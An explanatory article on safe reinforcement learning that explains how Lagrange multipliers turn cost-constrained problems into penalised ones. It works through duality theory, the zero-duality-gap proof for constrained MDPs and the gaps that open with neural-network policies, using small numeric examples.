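# Fixed and adaptive Lagrange multipliers in safe reinforcement learning

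## The constrained problem and what a Lagrange multiplier does

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, and training adjusts the policy to maximize the expected reward, which is the average total it earns. Safe reinforcement learning adds requirements about harm. In the standard version, the designer measures harm with a separate number, the cost, and looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit.

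A Lagrange multiplier is a weight that combines reward and cost into one objective, reward minus weighted cost, so that ordinary training methods can optimize it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this as often the most practical way to train a constrained policy. Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the choice of multiplier crucial to the method's success because it governs the trade-off between return and cost.

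### Return, cost and the limit

*Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by Ray, Achiam and Amodei, illustrates the problem with a set of simulated robots. The simplest robot can turn and drive forwards or backwards. It earns reward for moving towards a goal area and for reaching it, after which a new goal appears elsewhere. The floor is scattered with hazards, which are circles that the robot should avoid but can drive through. Each step on which the robot does something unsafe has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The layout changes at the start of each episode, so the robot can't rely on a memorised route. A robot trained on reward alone has no reason to go around a hazard between it and the goal.

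Write r_t for the reward at step t and c_t for the cost. The return and cost of a policy π over an episode of T steps are the expected totals:

J_R(π) = E[r_0 + r_1 + … + r_T]

J_C(π) = E[c_0 + c_1 + … + c_T]

Many texts, including *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, sum over infinitely many steps and multiply the term at step t by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is slightly below 1, so that later steps count for less. Both versions use the same duality terms.

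A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from state to state, the reward function, and one or more cost functions with a limit for each. Ray and colleagues take the framework from Eitan Altman's 1999 book and call it the de facto standard for constrained reinforcement learning. With a single cost and a limit d, the problem is to

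maximise J_R(π) over all policies π, subject to J_C(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if its average cost meets the limit. If d is 25 unsafe steps per episode, a policy that takes 0 unsafe steps in half its episodes and 50 in the other half is feasible. Designers who cannot accept episodes with 50 unsafe steps need a different constraint. Ray and colleagues list some that earlier researchers tried: a cap on the probability that the total cost exceeds some level, a cap on the average cost over the worst few per cent of outcomes, or a separate limit in every state.

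Policies in a CMDP may also randomise. With a single reward and no constraint, some deterministic policy is always optimal, but under a constraint the best deterministic policy can be much worse than the best randomised one. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives a two-state example in which banning randomisation can lose as much as the whole difference between the best and worst policies. It also includes a proof that checking whether any deterministic policy satisfies a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows an efficient way to do it in general. According to the post, engineers may still want deterministic policies, because a system that randomly chooses what each customer sees is hard to explain or hold to account.

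### Why designers state a limit

Instead of imposing a constraint, a designer could subtract a fixed multiple of the cost from the reward and train on the result. OpenAI's announcement *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the difference with a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer sets the fine before training and keeps it fixed, so reckless driving is still profitable if trips pay well enough. In the constrained version, the designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the training procedure adjusts the fine until the car meets that rate.

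A designer who sets the penalty by hand cannot tell from its value what collision rate will result. Ray and colleagues point out that there is no way to check, before running the algorithm, which trade-off parameter will give a desired safety level. Too small a penalty leads to unsafe behaviour, and too large a one may keep the agent from learning anything. Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) argue in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that tuning the weights can be as hard as solving the learning problem itself, because it amounts to designing a single reward that encodes every requirement.

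*Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025), which makes the general case for constraints over fixed penalties, reports some measurements of that tuning burden in supervised learning. In one experiment, the goal was a neural network with at least half its parameters removed, and finding a penalty weight that landed within one percentage point of that target took seven full training runs. In another, a classifier had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%, and none of 20 weights spread over six orders of magnitude came within a percentage point of it, though the paper acknowledges that a finer search might have found one. Neither task is a control problem, but the difficulty carries over because a penalty weight of, say, 0.3 can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the reward, unlike a limit of 25 unsafe steps.

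Ramirez and colleagues also argue that a stated limit improves accountability. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the safety requirement but can look like routine tuning, whereas raising a stated limit is a visible change that others can contest. Anyone can also check a finished policy against the limit.

Constraints don't suit every quantity. Where there is no natural threshold, as with a mild preference for smooth driving, Ramirez and colleagues themselves recommend a penalty. Safety requirements more often have a threshold because, as Ray and colleagues observe, there is usually a point past which lowering the cost further no longer makes the system usefully safer. A limit also doesn't fix a badly chosen cost function. Critics of constrained reinforcement learning say that it only moves the problem of specifying good behaviour from the reward to the cost. Ray and colleagues reply that designers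 can learn cost functions from human data just as they learn rewards, and conjecture that a rule such as not striking people should transfer between tasks better than a reward for assembling a particular widget.

### From the constraint to the dual problem

The Lagrangian joins return and cost in one expression, with a multiplier λ that may not be negative:

L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_C(π) − d)

When λ is fixed, the term λd is the same for every policy, so the policy that maximizes L is the one that maximizes J_R − λJ_C. Both totals run over the same steps, so this is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with reward r_t − λc_t at each step, and any standard algorithm can be applied to it. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, the documentation of a software library for safe reinforcement learning, leaves λd out of its Lagrangian, which doesn't change which policy is best while λ is fixed. The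 term matters once λ is also being chosen, because without it a larger λ would always lower the objective of a policy with positive cost, whether or not that policy met the limit. OmniSafe's rule for updating λ therefore includes d.

The Lagrangian encodes the constraint when an opponent sees the policy and then picks λ to minimize L. If the policy is within the limit, J_C − d is zero or negative, so λ = 0 minimizes L, and L equals the return. If the policy is over the limit, the opponent can drive L to minus infinity by raising λ without bound. Choosing the best policy against this opponent is therefore equivalent to solving the original constrained problem, whose optimal value P* is the best return of any feasible policy.

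Now reverse the order, so that the opponent commits to λ and the policy comes second. The value of the best reply is the dual function:

g(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ)

The dual problem is to find the λ ≥ 0 that makes g smallest. A λ that does so is an optimal multiplier, λ*, and the smallest value is D*. D* is at least P*. For any feasible π and any λ ≥ 0, the term −λ(J_C(π) − d) is zero or positive, so g(λ) ≥ L(π, λ) ≥ J_R(π). Every g(λ) is therefore an upper bound on the return of every feasible policy, including the best one. If g(2) is 30, for example, no policy that respects the limit can return 31. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* gives the same argument for minimisation problems, where the signs flip and the dual function is a lower bound.

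For any single policy, L is a straight line in λ, and g is the maximum of these lines at each λ, so g is convex. Any local minimum of g is therefore a global minimum, and g has only as many variables as there are constraints, however large the policy. These properties make the dual problem attractive, but, as Paternain and colleagues acknowledge, evaluating g exactly at even one λ means solving a complete reinforcement learning problem.

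The difference D* − P* is the duality gap. When it is zero, strong duality holds, and the dual problem has the same optimal value as the constrained problem. Boyd and Vandenberghe show that strong duality holds for a convex problem if it meets Slater's condition, which requires some candidate to satisfy the constraints strictly. For the robot, this requires a policy with J_C strictly below d, such as parking well clear of the hazards. The expected return is not a convex function of the policy, so their theorem does not apply directly, but Paternain and colleagues prove that the gap is still zero under Slater's condition when every policy is available.

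A zero gap has a consequence that goes by the name of complementary slackness. Let π* be the best feasible policy. The chain of inequalities above, with π* and λ* put in, begins at g(λ*) and ends at J_R(π*). Those are now equal, so everything between them is equal too, and

λ*(J_C(π*) − d) = 0.

At least one of the two factors, λ* and the unused cost allowance, is zero. If λ* is positive, the best policy uses its whole cost allowance, which means the constraint binds. If the best policy leaves some of the allowance unused, λ* is zero and the same policy would be best even without the limit.

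### The multiplier as a price

Let P(d) be the best feasible return when the limit is d. Plotting P(d) against d gives the trade-off curve between return and cost. The curve never falls as d increases, because a looser limit keeps every policy that was already feasible and may add new ones. Where the curve has a well-defined slope and the duality gap is zero, λ* equals that slope, which is the extra return per unit of additional allowed cost. OpenAI's collision fine is an everyday example of λ*.

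Boyd and Vandenberghe also derive a version that holds for large changes in the limit. Changing the limit from d to d + u adds λu to the Lagrangian of every policy, and so adds λu to g(λ). The new g is still a ceiling on the new best return, which gives

P(d + u) ≤ P(d) + λ*u.

Suppose the robot's best return is 18 at a limit of 25 unsafe steps, with λ* = 0.2. Tightening the limit to 20 then lowers the best return to 17 or less, while loosening it to 30 can raise the best return to 19 at most. So when λ* is high, tightening the limit will reduce the best return substantially, perhaps by more than λ* times the change in the limit, and when λ* is low, loosening the limit will gain little.

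The same relation can be drawn on a chart with cost on the horizontal axis and return on the vertical axis, where each policy is a point. Policies with equal Lagrangian values lie on a straight line of slope λ. The highest such line that still touches the set of achievable points has height g(λ) at the cost limit d. The dual problem is to find the slope λ that makes this height as low as possible.

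### Two actions and a limit of 0.4

A problem with one state and one decision contains all of these quantities. The fast action has reward 1 and cost 1, the slow action has reward 0 and cost 0, and the cost limit is 0.4. A policy is the probability p of choosing the fast action, and its return and cost both equal p.

The feasible policies are those with p ≤ 0.4, and the best of them has p = 0.4, for a return of 0.4. This policy has to randomise, because always going fast exceeds the cost limit and always going slow gives a return of 0. Always going slow does satisfy Slater's condition, since its cost of 0 is strictly below the limit of 0.4. Raising the limit to 0.5 would raise the best return to 0.5, so the trade-off curve has slope 1 at this limit, and a unit of cost should be worth a unit of return.

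The Lagrangian is

L(p, λ) = p − λ(p − 0.4) = p(1 − λ) + 0.4λ.

For the dual function, take the largest value over p between 0 and 1. When λ is below 1, the factor 1 − λ is positive, p = 1 is the best choice, and L comes to 1 − λ + 0.4λ. When λ is above 1 the factor is negative, p = 0 is best, and only 0.4λ is left. Together,

g(λ) = max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ.

This starts at 1 when λ = 0, falls to 0.7 at λ = 0.5, reaches its minimum of 0.4 at λ = 1, and rises to 0.8 by λ = 2.

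## When the dual problem has the same value as the constrained problem

In the two-action example, the minimum of the dual function is 0.4, which is also the best feasible return, so the duality gap is zero. If the designer bans randomisation, only p = 0 and p = 1 remain. Always going slow is then the only feasible policy, and the best feasible return falls to 0. The dual function doesn't change, because at every λ one of the two deterministic policies already maximised the Lagrangian. Its minimum is still 0.4, a return that no permitted policy achieves, so the duality gap is now 0.4.

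It is therefore worth checking whether the duality gap is zero before relying on a multiplier. For CMDPs it usually is, though the reason is not obvious.

### What holds without convexity

The inequality P* ≤ D*, called weak duality, follows from the definitions alone. As Boyd and Vandenberghe note, it therefore holds for both convex and non-convex problems.

The dual function is also convex whatever the original problem, because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines in λ, one for each policy. In the version without randomisation, g is the higher of two lines, 1 − 0.6λ for always going fast and 0.4λ for always going slow. They cross at λ = 1, where g has a kink. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, attribute such kinks to values of λ at which more than one policy maximises the Lagrangian. Since g is convex in this version even though the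 gap is 0.4, the convexity of the dual problem is not evidence that the gap is zero.

Closing the gap takes a property of the original problem. On the chart of cost against return, shade every point that has at least as much cost and at most as much return as some candidate policy. The height of the shaded region at cost d is P*. If the region is convex, some straight line touches it at the point (d, P*) and has the whole region on or below it. Call the slope of that line λ, which cannot be negative because the region extends to the right without limit. Every candidate then satisfies

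J_R(π) ≤ P* + λ(J_C(π) − d),

which rearranges to L(π, λ) ≤ P*. Since this holds for every candidate, g(λ) ≤ P*. Weak duality gives the opposite inequality, so the two values are equal and this λ is an optimal multiplier.

The argument fails if the only line touching the region at that point is vertical, because a vertical line has no slope to serve as λ. Slater's condition excludes this case by requiring a candidate with cost strictly below d. Part of the region then lies to the left of the vertical line at d and part to the right, so the line cuts through the region instead of bounding it.

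Without randomisation, the shaded region of the two-action example is a staircase with corners at (0, 0) and (1, 1). No line through (0.4, 0) stays above both corners. Randomised policies fill in the segment between the corners, and the line along that segment has slope 1, the value of λ* found earlier.

### Why the return is not concave in the policy

For the problem to be convex, the return must be concave in the policy and the set of feasible policies must be convex. *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proves with a small CMDP that both properties can fail.

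For example, a robot faces two gates in a row. It goes through the first with probability p and, if it does, through the second with probability q. Otherwise it stops. Passing the second gate brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, so without discounting the return and the cost both equal pq. Always stopping returns 0 and always going returns 1, but the policy halfway between them, p = q = 1/2, returns only 1/4. A concave function would be at least 1/2 there, so the return is not concave in (p, q). If the cost limit is 0.2, the policies (1, 0) and (0, 1) both satisfy it with cost 0, but the policy halfway between them has cost 1/4 and exceeds it.

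Averaging the probabilities gate by gate causes the trouble. If the robot instead flips a coin once, at the start, and follows one of the two policies for the whole episode, its return and cost are exactly the averages of the two policies' returns and costs. The proof that CMDPs have no duality gap changes variables so that this second kind of averaging becomes ordinary averaging.

### The proof, step by step

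Theorem 1 of Paternain and colleagues states that strong duality holds if the reward and cost functions are bounded, their totals are discounted, some policy meets Slater's condition, and the maximum is taken over all randomised policies. They write each constraint as a reward that must exceed a threshold, whereas the steps below use costs.

**Return and cost become linear.** The occupancy measure of a policy π is the discounted share of time it spends on each pair of state and action:

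ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × the sum over t of γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a).

The factor 1 − γ makes the shares add up to 1. The expected reward at step t is the sum over all pairs of r(s, a) times the probability of that pair at step t. Discounting these terms and adding them up over time gives

J_R(π) = (1/(1 − γ)) × the sum over s and a of r(s, a)ρ(s, a),

and the same formula with c(s, a) gives J_C(π). With continuous states and actions, integrals replace the sums. Both totals are now weighted sums of the same quantities ρ(s, a), with weights that do not depend on the policy.

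**The set of occupancy measures is convex.** Paternain and colleagues take this from a 1988 paper by Vivek Borkar. If an agent picks one of two policies at the start, choosing the first with probability α, its occupancy measure is αρ_1 + (1 − α)ρ_2, where ρ_1 and ρ_2 are the occupancy measures of the two policies. But this agent must remember which policy it picked, and the set should contain the occupancy measures of stationary policies, which look only at the current state. For finitely many states and actions, a proof in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* completes the argument.

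So let ν be the occupancy measure of any policy, including one with memory, and let ν(s) be the total share of time it spends in state s. Define a stationary policy by

π'(a|s) = ν(s, a)/ν(s),

with any choice of probabilities in states where ν(s) = 0. To see that π' has the same occupancy measure, write μ(s) for the probability of starting in s and P(s|s', a') for the probability of moving to s after taking action a' in s'. The shares of time have to balance, since the agent is in a state either because it started there or because it arrived from somewhere:

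ν(s) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × the sum over s' and a' of ν(s', a')P(s|s', a').

Replacing ν(s', a') with ν(s')π'(a'|s') turns this into a system of linear equations in the state shares alone. The state shares of π' satisfy the same system, which has only one solution because γ is below 1. The two policies therefore spend the same share of time in each state, and by the definition of π' they choose actions there in the same proportions.

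As well as convexity, the argument shows that any policy, even one that depends on history, has a stationary randomised counterpart with the same return and the same cost, so it is enough to search among stationary policies. In the two-gate example, suppose the robot flips a coin once to choose between always stopping and always going. It reaches the second gate only if the coin flip selects going, and then it always goes through. The stationary counterpart therefore has p = 1/2 and q = 1, and its return is 1/2, the same as for the coin flip.

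**The best return is concave in the limit.** Let P(d) again be the best return at limit d. Take two limits d_1 and d_2, with best policies π_1 and π_2, and a weight α between 0 and 1. By the previous step, some stationary policy has occupancy measure αρ_1 + (1 − α)ρ_2. Because cost is linear in the occupancy measure, this policy costs at most αd_1 + (1 − α)d_2, and because return is linear too, it returns αP(d_1) + (1 − α)P(d_2). The best policy at the intermediate limit does at least as well, so

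P(αd_1 + (1 − α)d_2) ≥ αP(d_1) + (1 − α)P(d_2).

If no policy meets one of the limits, its best return counts as minus infinity and the inequality holds trivially.

**Strong duality follows.** Paternain and colleagues finish with a standard theorem, named after Fenchel and Moreau, which says that Slater's condition and a concave P are enough for a zero gap. The touching line from the convex case shows why. A concave curve has a line that touches it at d and lies on or above it everywhere else, and by Slater's condition d is not at the left end of the curve, so the line can have a finite slope λ. Any policy π is feasible when the limit equals its own cost, and so

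J_R(π) ≤ P(J_C(π)) ≤ P(d) + λ(J_C(π) − d).

As before, this gives g(λ) ≤ P*, so the gap is zero. The same reasoning applies to several costs, with one multiplier for each. The proof requires the trade-off curve to be concave in the limit, but it doesn't require the return to be concave in the action probabilities.

### The equivalent linear program

When states and actions are finite, the change of variables turns the CMDP into a linear program, a problem with a linear objective and linear constraints, for which fast solvers exist. The unknowns are numbers x(s, a) ≥ 0, one for each pair, and the program is to

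maximise (1/(1 − γ)) × the sum of r(s, a)x(s, a),

subject to (1/(1 − γ)) × the sum of c(s, a)x(s, a) ≤ d,

and, for every state s, the sum over a of x(s, a) = (1 − γ)μ(s) + γ × the sum over s' and a' of x(s', a')P(s|s', a').

The last line is the balance equation again. Every occupancy measure satisfies it, and every non-negative solution is the occupancy measure of some policy. The solver returns an optimal x, and dividing each x(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. In the two-action example there is one state and no future, so γ = 0 and the balance equation reduces to x(fast) + x(slow) = 1. The cost limit requires x(fast) ≤ 0.4. The solution is x(fast) = 0.4 and x(slow) = 0.6, which are also the action probabilities.

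The linear program also implies that, with a single cost limit, some optimal policy randomises in at most one state. If the program has a solution, it has one at a corner of its feasible set, where the number of positive unknowns is at most the number of visited states plus the number of cost limits. Each visited state needs at least one positive unknown, so with one cost limit, at most one state can have a second.

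Multipliers are useful even though linear programming solves the problem exactly, because the linear program requires the transition probabilities, which a learning agent doesn't know. It also has an unknown for every pair of state and action, which is far too many for a robot that sees through a camera. Ding and colleagues prefer to search over policies directly because such methods can use a neural network instead of a table and can estimate what they need from simulated episodes.

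### What each assumption does

The first step swaps the order of summation and expectation. With infinitely many time steps, this can change the result, but it doesn't when rewards and costs are bounded and discounted. The bound also keeps the best return finite.

When states and actions are finite, Slater's condition is not needed to rule out a duality gap. The constrained problem is then a linear program, and Boyd and Vandenberghe note in their slides that a feasible linear program with a finite optimum has no duality gap. This holds even if no policy satisfies the limit strictly. If the limit in the two-action example is lowered to 0, only the slow policy is feasible and Slater's condition fails. The dual function becomes max(1 − λ, 0), whose minimum of 0 equals the best feasible return. But every λ from 1 upwards is optimal, so the optimal multipliers have no upper bound.

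With a continuum of actions, an optimal multiplier may not exist. Suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward √a and cost a, under a cost limit of 0. The best feasible return is 0, and for λ ≥ 1/2 the dual function is 1/(4λ), which approaches 0 as λ grows but never reaches it. The trade-off curve is vertical at its left end, which is the case that Slater's condition excludes.

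Where the condition does hold, it limits how large λ* can be. Suppose a policy π_s has a cost of at most d − ξ, where ξ > 0 is its safety margin. Ding and colleagues use the chain P* = g(λ*) ≥ L(π_s, λ*) ≥ J_R(π_s) + λ*ξ to conclude that

λ* ≤ (P* − J_R(π_s))/ξ.

In the original two-action example, the slow policy has return 0 and margin 0.4, so the bound is 0.4/0.4 = 1, which equals λ*. A designer who knows of a safe policy with a decent return and a wide margin can use the bound to estimate how far the multiplier may need to rise.

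The convexity step requires all randomised policies to be available. Deterministic policies alone give the gap of 0.4 at the start of this section, but they can have zero gap in continuous problems. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (Rozada, Ding and colleagues, 2024) proves this for problems where no single state has a positive probability of being the starting state or the next state. Random disturbances in physical systems usually make this condition true. The noise can then replace the coin flip. For example, a robot can go fast whenever its exact position falls in a region that it enters 40% of the time. Neural network policies also cannot represent every randomised policy, and Paternain and colleagues bound the resulting gap in a separate theorem.

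An agent that sees only part of its surroundings also has a restricted set of policies. *Finite-Time Guarantees for Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) handles this by treating a window of recent observations and actions as the state. The window only approximates the full history, but the error shrinks geometrically as the window gets longer, provided that the influence of old observations fades in a way that meets a certain condition.

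The last assumption is that every constraint limits an expected total with the same discount factor as the return, so one occupancy measure determines both totals. If cost had its own discount factor, choosing between two policies with a coin flip at the start would still average their returns and costs, but a stationary policy built from the occupancy measure for one discount factor would generally not match the total for the other. Checking whether a CMDP is feasible is also NP-hard when many constraints have distinct discount factors, according to a result by Eugene Feinberg cited in the blog post.

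The theorem does not cover limits on the probability of a very costly episode, for a related reason. A policy with 25 unsafe steps in every episode and one with either 0 or 50 at random can have identical occupancy measures, so any function of the occupancy measure has the same value for both. The theorem can cover some risk measures once they are rewritten. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) uses measures that penalise low rewards more heavily, each of which includes an auxiliary number that must be chosen. Once those numbers are fixed, every term is an expected discounted sum of a bounded function of state and action, and Theorem 1 applies directly.

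The convexity step can fail without discounting, as when a designer cares about the long-run average per step. Suppose an agent starts in the first of two rooms and can stay or move at each step. If it flips a coin once to choose between staying in the first room for good and moving to the second for good, it spends on average half its time in each room and, in the long run, none of it moving. A stationary policy can get close to this by moving very rarely, but it can't match it exactly, because it must keep moving between the rooms to spend time in both for ever.

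In *Learning Weakly Communicating Average-Reward CMDPs*, Yu, Baek and Lee (2026) prove that the duality gap is still zero in weakly communicating problems, where some stationary policy keeps returning to every state except those that all policies eventually leave for good. The set of occupancy measures may be non-convex, but it lacks only some boundary points of a convex set, and the missing points do not change the optimal value of the constrained problem or its dual. The theorem requires only that the problem be feasible, and they use Slater's condition later to bound λ*. Where no such policy exists because the agent can get trapped in separate parts of the environment, they consider it an open question whether the gap is zero for stationary policies.

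### The two bridges

Paternain and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a gridworld, a map of squares on which an agent moves up, down, left or right. The agent has to get from the left side to a goal on the right over one of two bridges. It earns 10 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step elsewhere. The shortest route crosses a bridge that the designers have marked unsafe, and the constraint requires the agent to avoid it with 99% probability. The policy is a table with separate action probabilities for each square, so it can come as close as desired to any stationary policy.

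Training alternates between improving the policy at the current λ and adjusting λ according to the constraint. In one version, the researchers solved the inner problem exactly. With λ fixed, this is an ordinary shortest-path problem with an added penalty for crossing the unsafe bridge, so Dijkstra's algorithm finds the best route. The measured duality gap fell to practically zero. In the other version, they replaced the exact solution with a single policy-gradient step, which slightly adjusts the action probabilities to increase the Lagrangian. The gap shrank more slowly and levelled off near zero. In both versions, the agent ended up crossing the safe bridge.

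The remaining gap in the second version comes from the optimisation, since both versions use the same problem and policy class. Paternain and colleagues attribute it to error in the inner maximisation, which has a term in the paper's convergence bound. Exact maximisation was possible only because the map was small and known, so the inexact version is more realistic for a robot learning from its own experience.

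Theorem 1 guarantees that D*, the lowest point of the dual function g, equals P*, the best return any feasible policy achieves, so a designer who could compute g would know that return without having found a policy that earns it. In *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, the same four researchers (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) later proved that every optimal policy maximises the Lagrangian at λ*, but a policy that maximises it may not be optimal. An algorithm that is given λ* may return a maximiser that breaks the limit.

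## Where a duality gap opens with neural network policies

The proof that a CMDP has no duality gap relies on every randomised policy being available. A neural network can represent only some of these policies, depending on its size and the form of its output, and training may not find the best of them. Constrained problems elsewhere in deep learning may have no occupancy measures. A larger network helps with only some of these difficulties.

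### Policies the network cannot represent

Banning randomisation in the two-action example opened a gap of 0.4. Milder restrictions open smaller gaps. If the policy can set the probability of going fast only to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, the best feasible choice is 0.25. The dual function depends only on the two extreme policies, so its minimum is still 0.4, and the gap is 0.15.

Paternain and colleagues bound this kind of loss in general. They call a class of policies ε-universal if, for every policy π, it contains a policy π_θ with similar action probabilities in every state s:

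the sum over a of |π(a|s) − π_θ(a|s)| ≤ ε.

Here θ is the network's weights, and an integral replaces the sum when actions are continuous. The five-level policy has ε = 0.25, because the probability of going fast can be off by up to 0.125 and the probability of going slow is then off by the same amount.

Let D_θ be the dual value when only the network's policies are available. It cannot exceed P*, the best feasible return over all policies, because a smaller set of policies gives a lower dual function. Theorem 2 of the paper limits how far below P* it can fall:

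P* ≥ D_θ ≥ P* − (B_R + λ_ε B_C) × ε/(1 − γ).

B_R and B_C are the largest absolute values of the reward and the cost at any step. λ_ε is the optimal multiplier for a stricter problem, in which the cost limit is lower by B_C ε/(1 − γ). With several constraints, the sum of their multipliers replaces λ_ε.

With ε = 0.01, γ = 0.99, a multiplier of 1, and rewards and costs of at most 1, the error term is (1 + 1) × 0.01/0.01 = 2. This is 2% of the largest possible return, 1/(1 − γ) = 100.

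The proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) when it converts a difference in occupancy measures into a difference in returns. It correctly shows that the occupancy measures of π and π_θ differ by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total, but a return is 1/(1 − γ) times a sum over the occupancy measure. With the factor restored, both the error term and the reduction in the cost limit contain ε/(1 − γ)². The error term in the example becomes 200, which exceeds the return of any policy, so the bound is vacuous.

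A small example confirms that the printed bound is too tight. An agent on a ledge earns 1 for every step it stays there and nothing once it jumps. Always staying returns 100. Suppose the network cannot give any action a probability below 0.5%, which makes its policies ε-universal with ε = 0.01. Its best policy jumps with probability 0.5% at each step and returns about 67. If the cost limit is too loose to matter, the multiplier is 0, and the printed bound allows a loss of 1, but the actual loss is about 33. The loss is so large because one wrong action affects every later step.

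The corrected error term still goes to zero as ε does, so the theorem's qualitative conclusion holds, but the network has to be much more accurate than the printed formula implies. In the example, ε would have to be 0.0001 to bring the term back down to 2. *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* extends the bound to risk measures with the single factor of 1/(1 − γ), so its error term probably needs the same correction.

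The corrected term also bounds the duality gap of the network's own problem, D_θ − P_θ, where P_θ is the best feasible return among the network's policies. If the cost limit is lowered by B_C ε/(1 − γ)², the network policy closest to the best unrestricted policy under the new limit exceeds that limit by at most the same amount, so it meets the original one. By the inequality derived earlier, lowering the limit reduces the return by at most λ_ε times the amount it was lowered, and the approximation reduces it by at most another B_R ε/(1 − γ)². P_θ is therefore within the corrected error term of P*, and D_θ lies between P_θ and P*.

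Paternain and colleagues tested the effect of restricting the policy class on their gridworld with two bridges. They merged neighbouring squares into blocks, so the agent had to use the same action probabilities everywhere in a block. The duality gap grew as the blocks got larger, and with the largest blocks the agent could not learn a successful policy. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) proves that, for policies that must be safe with high probability, the gap is arbitrarily small if the parametrisation is rich enough.

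Whether a network is rich enough depends on the form of its output as well as its size. Paternain and colleagues acknowledge that most policies in use are not universal approximators of distributions, because the network outputs only a mean and sometimes a variance. Suppose an agent chooses a speed a between 0 and 1, with reward a², cost a and a cost limit of 0.4. Mixing full speed and standstill returns 0.4, as in the two-action example. A network that outputs a single speed can return at most 0.16, at a = 0.4, which leaves a gap of 0.24. Adding a narrow bell curve around that speed, with a standard deviation of 0.1, raises the return only to 0.17. More layers would not help, but the designer could instead divide the speeds into bins and have the network output a probability for each bin.

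### Training that stops at a local maximum

Even if the network can represent every policy, training may not find the one that maximises the Lagrangian. Paternain and colleagues assume that, at every λ, the policy that training returns has a Lagrangian value within some δ of the maximum. Call this policy π_λ, let g_θ be the dual function for the network's policies, and let λ_θ be the multiplier that minimises it. By the assumption, g_θ(λ) is at most L(π_λ, λ) + δ. By definition, g_θ(λ_θ) is at least L(π_λ, λ_θ). Subtracting gives

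g_θ(λ) − g_θ(λ_θ) ≤ (λ_θ − λ)(J_C(π_λ) − d) + δ.

When the left side is greater than δ, the product on the right must be positive, so the measured cost is above the limit if λ is too low and below the limit if λ is too high. Raising λ when the cost exceeds the limit and lowering it otherwise therefore moves λ towards λ_θ. Once g_θ(λ) is within δ of its minimum, the same update can move λ away from λ_θ.

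Theorem 3 turns this into a guarantee for the whole procedure. After enough updates, the dual value satisfies

g_θ(λ) ≤ P* + ηB/2 + δ + κ,

where η is the step size of the multiplier update, B bounds the squared difference between cost and limit, and κ is a tolerance that the designer chooses. The number of updates needed is at most (λ_0 − λ_θ)²/(2ηκ), where λ_0 is the starting value. Smaller steps and more updates shrink the terms with η and κ, but they do nothing about δ. The error term of Theorem 2 still governs how far the dual value can fall below P*.

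The robot that passes two gates with probabilities p and q shows how large δ can be. Its return and cost were both pq, and the cost limit was 0.2. Suppose that passing the first gate also uses fuel worth 0.1, so the return is p(q − 0.1). If both probabilities start at 1%, the robot almost never reaches the second gate, and passing the first one lowers its return on average. Gradient ascent therefore lowers p to 0, after which the robot never reaches the second gate and cannot learn to raise q.

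The robot now has a return of 0 and a cost of 0. Since the cost is under the limit, λ stays at 0. The best policy at λ = 0 would return 0.9, so δ is at least 0.9. The best feasible policy has p = 0.2 and q = 1 and returns 0.18. The policy is already a complete table of action probabilities, so a larger network couldn't represent any new policies. Better exploration or a different starting point might solve the problem.

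### A problem with no way to average

In their proof that the duality gap is zero, Paternain and colleagues mix two policies by averaging their occupancy measures. In general, no equivalent operation exists for two settings of a network's weights. Averaging the weights gives a third network, whose loss may be far from the average of the other two losses.

Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which a single number x between 0 and π/2 is chosen to minimise cos x subject to sin x ≤ d. In the form used so far, the return is 1 − cos x and the cost is sin x. Both increase with x, so the best feasible x is the largest one allowed, arcsin d. For d = 0.4, this is x ≈ 0.41, and the return is about 0.083.

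Now fix a weight λ and maximise

1 − cos x − λ sin x.

The second derivative is cos x + λ sin x, which is positive inside the interval, so the function is convex and has its maximum at one of the two ends. Its value is 0 at x = 0 and 1 − λ at x = π/2. For any λ below 1, the maximiser is x = π/2, which has a cost of 1 and exceeds the limit. For any λ above 1, the maximiser is x = 0, which uses none of the allowed cost. At λ = 1, both ends are maximisers. No coefficient therefore recovers the constrained optimum, as Proposition 3 in the paper states.

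The slope of the penalised objective is zero at the constrained optimum when the weight is λ = d/√(1 − d²), or about 0.44 here. This weight is the Lagrange multiplier in the usual first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. But the penalised objective is convex, so the point of zero slope is its minimum, and gradient ascent that starts slightly to either side moves away from it.

The dual function is max(1 − λ, 0) + 0.4λ, as in the two-action example, because one of the two extreme choices again maximizes the Lagrangian. The dual function's minimum is 0.4 and the best feasible return is 0.083, so the gap is about 0.32.

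On the chart of return against cost, the possible values of x trace a quarter circle from (0, 0) to (1, 1), which lies below the straight line between those points. At a cost of 0.4, the return is 0.083 on the quarter circle and 0.4 on the straight line, and the difference is the duality gap. A line with slope λ lowered onto the quarter circle from above first touches it at an end, whatever the value of λ.

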